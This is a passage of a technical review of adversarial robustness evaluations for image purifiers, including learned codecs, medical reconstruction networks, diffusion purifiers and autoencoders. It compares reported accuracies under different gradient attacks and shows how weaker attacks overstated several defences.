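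| Codec | Trained on squared error | Trained on structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2016 | 14.0 dB (5.0) | 20.6 dB (10.7) |
| Ballé 2018 | 11.4 dB (3.7) | 16.5 dB (6.6) |
| Minnen | 10.4 dB (3.3) | 15.0 dB (5.6) |
| Cheng 2020 | 18.3 dB (8.2) | 14.0 dB (5.0) |
| NLAIC | 10.2 dB (3.2) | 15.0 dB (5.6) |

Three other codecs had ratios between 3.8 and 4.7. One of them uses an invertible network as its main component to avoid losing information, but this did not prevent the amplification. Random noise of the same size shrank, so someone who measured only random perturbations would have concluded that these codecs suppress changes to their input, even though each can enlarge a chosen change at least threefold.

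The attack did less damage at low bitrates than at high ones, because coarser rounding discards more of the picture and more of the perturbation with it. Chen and Ma also recorded the range of activations in the codec's compressed code for 10,000 training images. Attacked images pushed some channels far outside this range, especially channels that natural photographs barely use. This fits the idea that training leaves a network's response largely unconstrained in directions where the training images hardly vary.

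Chen and Ma found that a perturbation computed for one photograph caused similar damage when added to others, so an attacker doesn't need to compute a new one each time. It had much less effect on codecs with a different architecture. The attacks also made files larger because the codec's predictions about its own compressed code were no longer accurate. The increase was usually 4% to 18%, but it was 113% for the squared-error version of Cheng 2020.

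A classifier behind the codec may still work when the codec amplifies a perturbation, because the classifier may be insensitive to the direction of the enlarged perturbation. But we cannot assume that reconstruction shrinks every perturbation. *Amplification Trojan Network* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a preprocessing network can even be trained to amplify perturbations while leaving the classification of clean images intact.

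### Medical image reconstruction

Medical scanners can work faster or with less radiation if they take fewer measurements and a trained network reconstructs the image from the incomplete data. *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2020) searched for small changes to the input that would most damage the reconstructed image. In several networks for magnetic resonance imaging and computed tomography, nearly invisible changes produced severe artefacts. Some networks also failed to reproduce small added details, which could correspond to a tumour, and some gave worse images when they received more measurements than in training.

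Genzel, Macdonald and März disputed how general the problem is in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Neural Networks* (2023). They computed worst-case perturbations for standard networks and for total-variation minimisation, a classical method with proven stability, and found the networks about as resilient. Part of the disagreement concerns training. Adding random noise to the measurements during training made networks considerably more stable, whereas training on noiseless data does not train a network to ignore small errors in its input.

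Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, attacked classical and untrained methods as well as trained networks. All of them were sensitive to small perturbations chosen for them. BM3D was not tested this way, and the result is a reason to doubt that a denoiser is safe merely because it was not trained.

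## Attack experiments on diffusion purifiers

A diffusion purifier runs its denoising network many times, so an attacker's gradient has to pass through a very long computation. It also draws new random noise for every image, so the computation changes each time. Both features weaken attacks, which makes the purifier look more robust than it is.

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers reported robust accuracies for DiffPure of 70.64%, 46.84%, 45.83% and 16.8%, all on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The purifier stayed essentially the same, but the first two drops came from better attacks and the last came from a change in what the attacker was allowed to know.

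### Gradients through a hundred denoising steps

To compute a gradient, software normally stores all the intermediate results of the forward pass and then works backwards through them. The memory needed grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps, which is about a hundred in DiffPure.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to avoid this problem. They wrote the reverse process as a stochastic differential equation, whose gradient can be found by numerically solving a second equation in the opposite direction. The solver doesn't need the stored results, so memory use stays constant. They used these gradients in AutoAttack, averaging them over 20 random draws (EOT). Under this attack, DiffPure classified 70.64% of 512 test images correctly. The best comparable classifier from adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, scored 65.24%. DiffPure therefore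 seemed to outperform the leading defence.

The adjoint gradient is exact in theory, but its quality in practice depends on the solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced it with the gradient of a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so the attacker can compute gradients through a purifier with fewer steps and test the perturbation on the full one. With 40 gigabytes of memory, they could compute gradients through at most 20 denoising steps. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients, so the adjoint attack had overstated its robustness by more than 27 points.

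Measured robustness also depended on the attack. With the surrogate process, 63.60% of images were still classified correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 46.84% under PGD, which took 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 draws. Lee and Kim note that AutoAttack may be a poor choice for randomised defences, although developers of purifiers often rely on it.

They also tested SODEF, a defence that doesn't use a diffusion model and is small enough that they could compute exact gradients. The classifier's robust accuracy was 53.69% without SODEF. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attacker used adjoint gradients, but the accuracy was 49.28% when the attacker used exact gradients, so SODEF had made the classifier easier to attack.

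Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed exact gradients through all of DiffPure's steps by checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass. This saves memory but takes longer. Robust accuracy was 45.83% with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws, 45.64% with 40 draws, and 46.16% with 400 steps. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so adding steps or draws had stopped strengthening the attack.

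Li and colleagues present their result as an improvement on an earlier figure of 51.13%, but Lee and Kim report that figure for a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. They report 46.84% for the smaller WideResNet-28-10. If Li and colleagues tested the smaller classifier, exact gradients lowered accuracy by only about one point, and the shortened purifier was already a good approximation.

The table collects these results for DiffPure. In every row, the purifier makes new random draws when it is tested.

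| Gradients | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity in place of the purifier | BPDA with EOT | 81.40% |
| Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.38% |
| Adjoint method | AutoAttack with EOT | 70.64% |
| Shortened purifier | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Shortened purifier | PGD with EOT | 46.84% |
| Exact, by checkpointing | PGD with EOT | 45.83% |

Under the better attacks, DiffPure went from outperforming adversarial training to trailing it. In Lee and Kim's tests, the strongest adversarially trained classifiers of the same size kept about 66% accuracy under PGD, nearly 20 points more than DiffPure. Nie and colleagues had reported that the two defences worked better together than either did alone. But when Lee and Kim put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, its robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%, and to 52.97% when they doubled the number of noising steps.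 This is probably because the classifier already tolerated small perturbations, so shrinking them helped little, while the purifier's changes to the image reduced accuracy.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the correction was much smaller. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier, and Lee and Kim measured 38.71%. Lee and Kim could run only 20 PGD steps, a tenth of the number they used on CIFAR-10, so a longer attack might lower the figure further.

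### Why the identity is a poor stand-in

BPDA takes little compute when it replaces the purifier's backward pass with the identity. According to Lee and Kim, most developers of diffusion purifiers considered this version the strongest practical attack for that reason.

Diffusion purifiers return images that are not close to their inputs, and they respond more to changes in some directions than in others, so the identity function is a poor approximation of both their outputs and their derivatives. An attacker who relies on this approximation uses much of the perturbation budget on changes that the purifier will remove.

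Lee and Kim's tests of GDMP, a guided purifier, show that making the output resemble the input doesn't solve the problem. GDMP's optional guidance keeps the output close to the input in squared error or structural similarity. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Guidance | Clean images | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
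| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The version guided by structural similarity has almost no robustness to attacks that use gradients through the purifier, probably because the guidance pulls the output back towards the attacked image and restores part of the perturbation. Under BPDA, all three versions look about equally robust, so a designer who tested only with BPDA would sensibly choose this one for its higher clean accuracy.

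Lee and Kim's own purifier, which repeats noising and denoising eight times, scored 88.40% under BPDA with EOT and 55.82% under PGD with EOT. A BPDA result is therefore weak evidence of how a diffusion purifier would perform against a better attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies BPDA as ineffective against this kind of purifier.

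### Purifiers that optimise the image

Some newer purifiers don't run the reverse process at all. They start from the input image and change it step by step to lower a loss L, which measures how implausible the image is according to a diffusion model or a similar network. With plain gradient descent and a step size η, one step is

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η∇L(zₖ)

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, explain why attacks on such purifiers often use the wrong gradient. The attacker needs the derivative of each step with respect to its input, which is

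I − η∇²L(zₖ)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of L. The second derivatives appear because the purifier's step already contains a gradient, and the attacker has to differentiate it again. Software commonly treats that inner gradient as a constant unless the user asks otherwise. The second term then disappears, every step has the derivative I, and the whole purifier looks like the identity. The attacker believes the gradient is exact but has in effect run BPDA.

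The error grows with the number of steps. Suppose each step multiplies a perturbation by 0.99 in one direction and by 0.8 in another. After 20 steps, the true factors are 0.82 and 0.01, but the faulty gradient uses 1 for both. Averaging over random draws can't correct this, because every gradient in the average has the same error.

Wesego and Rooshenas repeated the evaluation of CLIPure, a 2025 purifier that performs this kind of optimisation using the image–text model CLIP. In the original evaluation, two versions had robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10. Both fell to 0.0% when the attack included the second derivatives.

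*TARO* also introduces a purifier of this type, which combines denoised images from several noise levels. Its robust accuracy was 88.27% under PGD with EOT, but the attack used a single step to approximate the gradient through the purifier's steps. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with gradients through the whole optimisation, the same version scored 71.09%. A version that also uses a model of adversarial perturbations scored 87.50%, compared with 91.01% on clean images.

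Those two results come from only 128 images, so the first has a standard error of about 4 points. AutoAttack was also the weaker attack in Lee and Kim's tests of randomised purifiers. The purifier's developers reported the results themselves, and DiffPure's reported accuracy looked equally convincing before other researchers attacked it.

### Fixing the random draws

In all the DiffPure tests so far, the purifier drew new random numbers after the attacker had finished. Yuezhang and Wei instead fixed the random numbers for both noising and denoising, which made the purifier a deterministic function, and used the same numbers when computing the perturbation and when testing it. The table compares the resulting accuracies with those from new draws.

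| Test | New draws, no EOT | New draws, EOT | Fixed draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD, budget 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, BPDA, budget 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Yuezhang and Wei treat the accuracy with fixed draws as the purifier's genuine robustness. They call the rest the randomness residual and attribute it to gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist but the attacker's gradients don't lead to them. By this account, most of the previously reported robustness was residual. The genuine part is still useful, since an undefended classifier has a robust accuracy of zero at the CIFAR-10 budget. The 16.8% figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who independently proposed the same kind of test. Yuezhang and Wei cite it alongside the earlier results for DiffPure.

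The size of the residual depends on how well the attacker handles new random draws. The EOT attack in this experiment left 59.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, whereas the attacks by Lee and Kim and by Li and colleagues left about 46%. Starting from 46% instead of 59.3% shrinks the residual from about 36 points to about 22, though the purifiers and settings may differ in detail.

### EOT as a transfer attack

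A transfer attack computes a perturbation on one system and uses it against another. Yuezhang and Wei argue that EOT is a transfer attack. It averages the gradient over many random draws to find a perturbation for the average purifier, but the test uses a single draw, which amounts to a different purifier.

They checked the idea by computing perturbations under one fixed set of random draws and testing them under another. Accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, close to the results of ordinary attacks on the random purifier. Accuracy was slightly higher than under ordinary PGD, probably because PGD uses new draws at every step, which averages over some of the randomness.

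So little carries over because the perturbations point in mostly different directions. Two perturbations for the same image, computed under different fixed draws, had an average correlation of only 0.08. The EOT perturbation had a correlation of 0.17 with the one computed for the draws used in the test. Unrelated directions among 3,072 pixel values would typically have correlations within about 0.02 of zero, so the perturbations are weakly related.

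To connect these correlations with accuracy, Yuezhang and Wei proposed a spherical-cap model. All perturbations of a given length around an image form a sphere. The model assumes that the harmful ones form a cap around a single worst direction, like the ice around a pole. A perturbation of length ε, whose correlation with the worst direction is ρ, changes the prediction when

ρε > γ

where γ is the distance to the decision boundary in the worst direction. Changes in any other direction have no effect.

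The model predicts a sudden change as a perturbation turns from a random direction towards the worst one. Yuezhang and Wei tested this on a classifier without a purifier, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 random directions for each. They mixed each random direction with the PGD direction, keeping the perturbation's length constant while increasing PGD's share from 0 to 1. On average, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% while PGD's share rose by only about 0.11, which is consistent with a cap with a sharp edge. The change was more gradual for a small group of images, which lay so close to the decision boundary that random perturbations could already fool the classifier.

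With fixed draws, a purifier and classifier together have their own worst direction. The model therefore also predicts that accuracy will be lower the more closely another attack's direction matches the worst direction for the draws in the test. This held for random noise, PGD with different numbers of steps, and EOT, but their correlations with the worst direction were all below about 0.2. The only other point was the fixed-draw attack itself, which has a correlation of 1 by definition, so the relationship is untested between those values.

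Assuming a single cap is probably too simple. EOT lowered accuracy from 86.0% on clean images to 59.3%, but a correlation of 0.17 puts only about a sixth of the perturbation's length in the worst direction, which should fool the classifier only on images close to the boundary. Yuezhang and Wei allow for several separate caps around one image, and found that attacks also exploit curves in the decision boundary.

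They expect EOT with many more draws to match the worst direction better and lower accuracy further. However, simple geometry suggests a limit. Suppose the worst directions for any two sets of draws have a correlation of 0.082, the more precise value of the measured average. The average of N such directions then has a correlation with a new one of

0.082√N / √(1 + 0.082(N − 1))

This is 0.23 for 20 draws and 0.25 for 40, and it never exceeds √0.082, or about 0.29. The calculation is only a guide, because real attacks don't simply average finished perturbations, but it fits Li and colleagues' finding that doubling the number of draws made almost no difference. If it is roughly right, more computing can close only a small part of the gap between EOT and the fixed-draw attack. The rest exists because the attacker doesn't know which draws the purifier will make.

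### Whether randomness counts as a defence

The argument for counting randomness is that a deployed purifier can draw new noise for every image, and an attacker cannot know that noise in advance. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep it secret. On this view, the fixed-draw test gives the attacker information that no real attacker would have, and its 23.7% figure applies to a system that nobody needs to deploy. The relevant figure would be the accuracy under the best attack so far on the random purifier, which is about 46% for DiffPure.

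One objection is that part of the apparent benefit has already disappeared under better attacks. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a version that adds random noise at the start but denoises deterministically. Robust accuracy was 70.64% for DiffPure and 39.86% for the other version, a difference they attributed partly to the protection that randomness gives.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with exact gradients, using DDIM for deterministic denoising, and measured 45.83% for the random version and 41.21% for the deterministic one. In Lee and Kim's tests with 200 noising steps, the deterministic version was slightly ahead, 51.29% to 50.43%. The earlier gap of about 31 points shrank to a few points or disappeared in these tests, so most of it had come from the difficulty of attacking the random version with the earlier gradients. These experiments keep the first stage's noise,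 so they don't show how much protection that noise gives.

Another objection is that attackers can try again, while robust accuracy normally counts only one submission per image. A robust accuracy of 46% could mean that the attack always fails on 46% of images and always works on the rest, so repeated attempts don't help. It could also mean that every attacked image has an independent 46% chance of being classified correctly on each attempt, in which case an attacker who tries five times succeeds at least once on 98% of images.

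How much this matters depends on the use. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter may need only one success and can often resubmit, whereas a car's camera processes a road sign many times and may combine the results. Reusing the same random draws for identical images would stop an attacker from gaining by resubmitting the same image, but the attacker could change one pixel slightly to get new draws.

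A defender can also purify each image several times and take a majority vote of the predictions. Suppose an attacked image is misclassified on 20% of draws, always as the same wrong class. An attacker who can retry will soon succeed against a single purification, but a vote over 40 draws is wrong only about once in 50,000 times. If the image is misclassified on 60% of draws, voting helps the attacker, because a single purification would still be right 40% of the time while the vote is usually wrong. Voting therefore removes most of the randomness, and the result depends on whether the attacker can push the error rate above 50%.

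Voting also weakens the argument that EOT is a transfer attack. The attacker optimises against an average over draws, and with voting the defender also predicts from many draws, so the attack and the test involve nearly the same system. Lee and Kim tested DiffPure-style purifiers that combine several runs by voting. With 200 noising steps and 40 runs, clean accuracy rose by 8.17 points, while robust accuracy under PGD with EOT stayed about the same.

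Robust accuracy did not fall when the mismatch between an averaged attack and a single draw disappeared. It should have fallen if the benefit of randomness came entirely from that mismatch, which suggests that averaging over noise gives some protection of its own. But the attack also reduced the combined system's accuracy more than the single purifier's, because the combined system started from a higher clean accuracy. Voting is also slower, since 40 runs take 40 times as much computing on a purifier that Nie and colleagues already considered too slow for real-time use.

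### Newer attacks and transfer between purifiers

Several attacks now target diffusion purifiers specifically. Wang and colleagues describe how three of them differ from PGD with EOT:

- DiffAttack (2023) uses the intermediate images of the diffusion process and adds a loss that pushes the reconstruction off course.
- DiffHammer (2024) replaces EOT's plain average with a loss based on expectation–maximisation, a statistical method for problems with hidden variables.
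- DiffBreak (2025) limits how different the image looks according to LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, and sets no ℓ∞ limit.

All three compute gradients through a shortened DDIM process, much as Lee and Kim did. Wang and colleagues judge DiffHammer less effective than plain PGD with EOT and a DDIM surrogate. They judge DiffBreak less effective too when both attacks have the same LPIPS limit. Since the PGD attack is their own, other researchers would need to confirm the ranking.

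DiffBreak's perturbations are mostly low-frequency, like much of the natural image content that a denoiser learns to keep. Wesego and Rooshenas ran the attack on CIFAR-10 against a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoising purifier, and both had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The version of their own purifier that includes a model of adversarial perturbations had a robust accuracy of 90.10%, but they tested it on only 64 images per trial. The DiffPure result isn't comparable with 46% or 16.8% because the perturbations can exceed the usual per-pixel budget. It does show that low-frequency changes can defeat DiffPure when the attacker isn't held to that budget.

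An attacker may not need the defender's purifier. Lee and Kim computed perturbations through a purifier with random denoising (DDPM) and tested them on one with deterministic denoising (DDIM), then did the reverse. With 100 noising steps, the DDIM purifier's robust accuracy was 37.15% against perturbations made for it and 40.51% against those made for DDPM. The DDPM purifier's robust accuracy was 44.77% against perturbations made for it and 46.68% against those made for DDIM. The mismatch in denoising method raised robust accuracy by only two or three points.

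Wang and colleagues extended the test to eight purifiers: two simple filters, JPEG compression, and five diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure. They computed the perturbations with a ninth purifier, based on DDIM. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and the attacker received no gradients or outputs from the purifier under attack. They included only images that all the systems classified correctly before the attack. On average, 80.4% of the perturbations still caused an error.

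That average covers simple filters as well as diffusion purifiers, so it may overstate how well the attack transfers to the strongest purifiers. All the systems used the same classifier, which the attacker knew, but that can't fully explain the result, because perturbations computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers. The attacker had to account for a purifier about as strong as the one under attack, but it didn't have to be the same one.

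EOT's averaging over random draws probably explains why this transfer occurs even though Yuezhang and Wei found that perturbations hardly carry over from one set of draws to another. A perturbation computed for a single set of draws is fitted to the details of those draws. EOT keeps what works across many draws, and much of that is likely to work across different diffusion purifiers too, since they all learn to preserve the structure of natural images.

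Wang and colleagues used only one purifier to compute perturbations that worked on most of the others. Keeping the choice of purifier secret, or switching between several at random, therefore gives less protection than it seems to, as Carlini and Wagner had already found with MagNet's autoencoders.

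## Controlled comparisons of network designs

DiffPure's reported accuracy changed by about 25 percentage points when only the attack changed, so we can learn little about two purifiers' designs by comparing their results under different attacks. Some researchers have therefore kept the classifier, data and type of attack the same and varied only the purifier. These comparisons are more informative, although one attack can still suit some designs better than others.

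### Four kinds of autoencoder

*Evaluating the Robustness of Defense Mechanisms based on AutoEncoder Reconstructions*, by Hlihor, Volpi and Malagò, compares four ways of training an autoencoder. A plain autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. A variational one also has a penalty that keeps its codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution. A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy image and learns to return the clean original. A contractive one has a penalty on ‖∂h/∂x‖², where h is the code and x is the image, so that small changes to the image change the code less.

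They placed these networks in front of small classifiers for MNIST digits, photographs of clothing and Belgian traffic signs. They computed the attack through the autoencoder and classifier together, using the Carlini and Wagner method with a cap on the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm.

The plain and denoising versions both received noisy images in training, and only the target output differed. Using the clean image as the target improved robust accuracy in three of the six comparisons, two of them on digits, and did no apparent harm in the other three. More training noise also made the combined networks more robust. Both results fit the Gaussian analysis, in which a denoiser for stronger noise shrinks perturbations more.

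The contractive penalty helped slightly in some cases and did nothing or reduced accuracy in others, possibly because it constrains only the encoder, so the decoder can compensate by responding more strongly to small changes in the code. Hlihor and colleagues also found no clear link between accuracy and how far attacks moved the codes relative to their spread. Attacks moved the codes of plain and variational autoencoders by similar distances, but the plain autoencoder's codes were spread about three times as widely, so their relative displacement was smaller.

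Increasing the variance of the variational autoencoder's random draws improved accuracy against large perturbations but reduced it somewhat on clean images. The attack was computed with the random draws switched off, because they make gradients noisy. It did not average over draws, so part of the improvement may come from attacking a deterministic network and then testing a random one.

### Training against new attacks

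Liao and colleagues' U-Net failed against adaptive attacks after training on a stored set of attacked images. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, computed new attacks throughout training, each time through the current purifier D and a fixed classifier C. They adjusted the purifier to minimise the average of

max over δ of L(C(D(x+δ)), y) + λ · d(D(x), x)

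The first term is the classification loss under the worst perturbation that PGD can find. The second is the reconstruction error on the clean image, weighted by λ. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has access to the whole system. The one-step attack had a budget of 8/255, and the ten-step PGD attack probably had the same budget.

| Defence | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
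|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 22.6% | 10.4% |
| Denoiser trained as Liao and colleagues did | 83.3% | 18.1% | 9.7% |
| U-Net trained on new attacks | 63.5% | 50.8% | 43.6% |
| Adversarially trained classifier, no purifier | 71.1% | 52.1% | 48.2% |

Training the purifier on new attacks raised accuracy under PGD by 34 points but lowered clean accuracy by 20. The adversarially trained classifier had higher accuracy in both cases, so the purifier's main advantage is that it can protect other classifiers without retraining. On MNIST, an autoencoder trained with one classifier gave 94.8% accuracy under PGD in front of that classifier and 88% to 91% in front of three others. Accuracy fell to 71.8% in front of a classifier without convolutional layers, but training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised this to 85.4%.

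The same CIFAR-10 purifier scored only 0.2% under the Carlini and Wagner attack. Li, Tian and colleagues conclude that their training gives no protection against ℓ2 attacks on this dataset. But they list no limit on perturbation size, and an unlimited attack should defeat any classifier, so the size of the perturbations would have been more informative. On MNIST, the attack left 82.7% of digits correctly classified, which suggests that its search often failed, since a large enough change can turn any digit into another.

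### Robustness without masked gradients

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* that an autoencoder can resist attacks even when its gradients are useful to the attacker. They trained a plain autoencoder on squared error, placed it in front of a standard classifier and attacked both together. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder raised accuracy under PGD from 2.58% to 5.14% at a budget of 5/255 and from 0.19% to 0.55% at 10/255.

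The direct attack was far stronger than attacks computed on separately trained networks with the same architecture, which left 44.91% of images correctly classified at 10/255. If masked gradients had caused this resistance, the transferred attacks might have worked better than the direct one, so the direct attack's gradients were clearly useful. The average gradient on CIFAR-10 was also slightly larger with the autoencoder than without it.

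The evidence against gradient masking is good for CIFAR-10, but almost no robustness remains there at a perturbation budget of 10/255. Gains were larger on MNIST, where accuracy rose from 30.63% to 71.24% at a budget of 20/255. Kim and colleagues say that smaller gradients may account for part of the MNIST gain, although their own table shows larger gradients.

They suggest that autoencoders are robust because they learn features without using class labels, whereas attacks target information about the class. To test this, they trained one encoder to both reconstruct and classify digits. Giving reconstruction more weight raised accuracy under PGD from 28.78% to 39.86% at 20/255, but only from 0.02% to 0.51% at 50/255. Too much weight on reconstruction made the classifier less robust overall.

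### Codecs that produce realistic images

Some learned codecs have a setting for how realistic their output should be, which allows a more direct test of one design feature. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes realism from distortion. Distortion is the distance between a picture and its reconstruction. Realism is measured over collections of pictures, and is higher when the distribution of reconstructions is closer to that of natural images. A realistic codec may replace the lost texture of a tree with plausible leaves that were not in the photograph.

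Training minimises

file size + λ · distortion − β · realism

so a larger β gives more realistic pictures. Two of the codecs, CRDR and MRIC, let the user change β without changing the network. HiFiC is a realistic counterpart of an older codec, Hyperprior.

Räber and colleagues ran several adaptive attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier, with each codec processing the ImageNet images first. The table lists the classifier's lowest accuracy with each codec in these tests. Most attacks had ten steps.

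| Codec | Clean images | Budget 4/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 0.98% | 0.00% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 1.80% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 26.68% | 2.90% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 39.00% | 6.40% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 2.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 34.50% | 7.98% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 16.43% | 0.34% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 0.01% |

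The realistic version was more robust in every pair. CRDR provides better evidence than Hyperprior and HiFiC, because the clean accuracies of those two suggest that they also differ in how much image detail they preserve.

On 5,000 images at a budget of 4/255, increasing PGD from 10 to 400 steps lowered accuracy from 36.10% to 19.22% for high-realism CRDR and from 16.24% to 7.68% for low-realism CRDR. The gap between them narrowed from about 20 points to under 12. The high-realism version's higher clean accuracy explains only part of the remaining gap, because that version kept 31% of its clean accuracy under the 400-step attack, while the low-realism version kept 17%.

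Räber and colleagues offer two explanations. Realistic reconstructions contain fewer unnatural artefacts that could confuse the classifier, and the invented detail may hide the perturbation. They also found that attacks on CRDR mostly changed the edges of objects, because the codec did not let the attacker add noise evenly across the picture. When realism was high, the attacks also changed the invented texture. To make these changes visible, they magnified the perturbations ten times but the differences between reconstructions only three times, which suggests that CRDR enlarged the perturbations.

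Their explanation conflicts with Yuezhang and Wei's finding that similarity between purified and natural images, measured by FID, does not predict robustness across purifiers. It also conflicts with the codec results across architectures. HiFiC is designed for realism, yet at both budgets in the table it was less robust than the low-realism versions of CRDR and MRIC. Räber and colleagues varied realism by changing the training parameter β, which could also have altered how much the codec enlarges a perturbation. Measuring D(x+δ) − D(x) at each setting would help separate the two effects.

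Both findings could hold if realism mainly affects where the purified clean image lies relative to the classifier's decision boundary. A natural-looking reconstruction may lie further from the boundary, so the classifier can tolerate a larger surviving perturbation. Realism would then improve robustness even if it did not shrink the perturbation.

### Testing codecs for masked gradients

Attacks that use Hyperprior's exact gradients overstate its robustness. After 400 PGD steps at a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 78.92%, almost the same as on clean images. When Räber and colleagues replaced the gradients with random numbers, accuracy was 79.22%, so the real gradients had not helped the attack. They then trained a U-Net to imitate the codec and used its gradients in a BPDA attack, which reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

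Repeated compression caused a similar problem. With 50 rounds of JPEG compression, accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 67.92% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% when the attacker computed them through a single round.

CRDR's gradients were much more useful. Exact gradients gave the strongest or nearly the strongest attack at small budgets, and accuracy approached zero at large ones. The classifier's loss varied about equally around an attacked image at both realism settings, so greater realism did not appear to make the gradients less reliable. The loss still varied about six times as much as it did for the classifier alone.

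Räber and colleagues argue that changing the perturbation budget does not affect gradient masking, so the accuracy that remains at small budgets must be genuine. This doesn't follow, because an attack with poor gradients may succeed at a large budget, where harmful perturbations are plentiful, and miss the few that exist at a small one.

Other results suggest that some masking remains. At 8/255, computing gradients at a different realism setting lowered the accuracy of high-realism CRDR from 23.92% to 21.18%. At 16/255, gradients from the imitation U-Net lowered it to 7.98%, compared with 13.93% for exact gradients. Räber and colleagues acknowledge some masking when they apply CRDR repeatedly. They did not combine these methods with 400-step attacks, so the true accuracy at 4/255 may be well below 19.22%.

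The CRDR paper describes the network's robustness as comparable to that of diffusion purifiers, citing 35.88% for CRDR and 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier. But CRDR's figure comes from a ten-step attack, and it fell to 23.30% after 50 steps. CRDR's speed advantage is much clearer. It processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while the diffusion purifier takes more than an hour.

CRDR also reduced the accuracy of all 11 adversarially trained classifiers that Räber and colleagues tested, by 3.9 to 6.0 points at a budget of 4/255. Kim and colleagues saw a similar loss with their autoencoder on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, and Lee and Kim saw one with DiffPure. Adding a purifier to a robust classifier can therefore make it easier to attack.

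### Adding more noise to a diffusion purifier

NADD, Nguyen and colleagues' purifier, adds far more noise than other diffusion purifiers and then pulls the image back towards the input. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of 16, compared with about 0.33 in the earlier example with ᾱₜ = 0.9.

The pull is towards a target x + δ + u, where x + δ is the input and u is a random vector with a length between 0.75 and 1. This offset is meant to keep the output close enough to the input to preserve its content, but far enough away to avoid restoring the perturbation. Substituting the correction into NADD's update rule gives

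next image = w · (x + δ + u) + (1 − w) · (ordinary denoising step)

The weight w changes with the noise level t:

w = ((t − t₁) / t_N)^0.03

Here t₁ and t_N are the smallest and largest noise levels in the schedule. If t_N is 80, the usual maximum in the diffusion framework that NADD builds on, w is about 0.95 at the start and still 0.86 when the correction stops at t = 0.585, so each step replaces most of the current image with the target. After two steps, less than 1% of the initial noise remains.

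The high initial noise may matter less than its size suggests. From t = 0.585 onwards, the network removes noise from an image that contains much less noise than it was trained to remove. This stage resembles Yuezhang and Wei's denoising-only variant, which shrinks perturbations more than the full purifier. A weak effect of initial noise would explain why clean accuracy barely changed when Nguyen and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 32.

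They found that robust accuracy rose with the initial noise up to about 16 and then fell. When they continued the correction to the end, robust accuracy dropped almost to zero, because the purifier had restored the perturbation. Lee and Kim had found the same weakness in guided purifiers that kept their output too close to the input.

Nguyen and colleagues also give a theorem about the distance between the input and the image when the correction stops. It guarantees that the image will not be too close to the input only if the minimum distance is below 1/(2√(2π)N), where N is the number of noise levels. With N = 38 this limit is about 0.005, but the experiments use a minimum distance of 0.75, which the theorem doesn't cover.

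In the CIFAR-10 tests, NADD needed few enough steps for the attacker to compute full gradients. It scored 59.52% accuracy against PGD with 200 steps, 20 random draws per gradient and a budget of 8/255. Under the same type of attack and with the same classifier architecture, Lee and Kim's purifier had scored 55.82%, DiffPure 46.84% and the best adversarially trained classifier 66.01%. NADD scored higher under AutoAttack, at 71.09%, so AutoAttack again appears to be the weaker attack on a randomised purifier.

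On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255 and call it a record. They compare it with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 38.71% for DiffPure, but Lee and Kim measured both using PGD with EOT. Unless the AutoAttack label is a mistake, the two-point lead comes from comparing results under different attacks. On CIFAR-10, switching between these attacks changed NADD's accuracy by more than 11 points.

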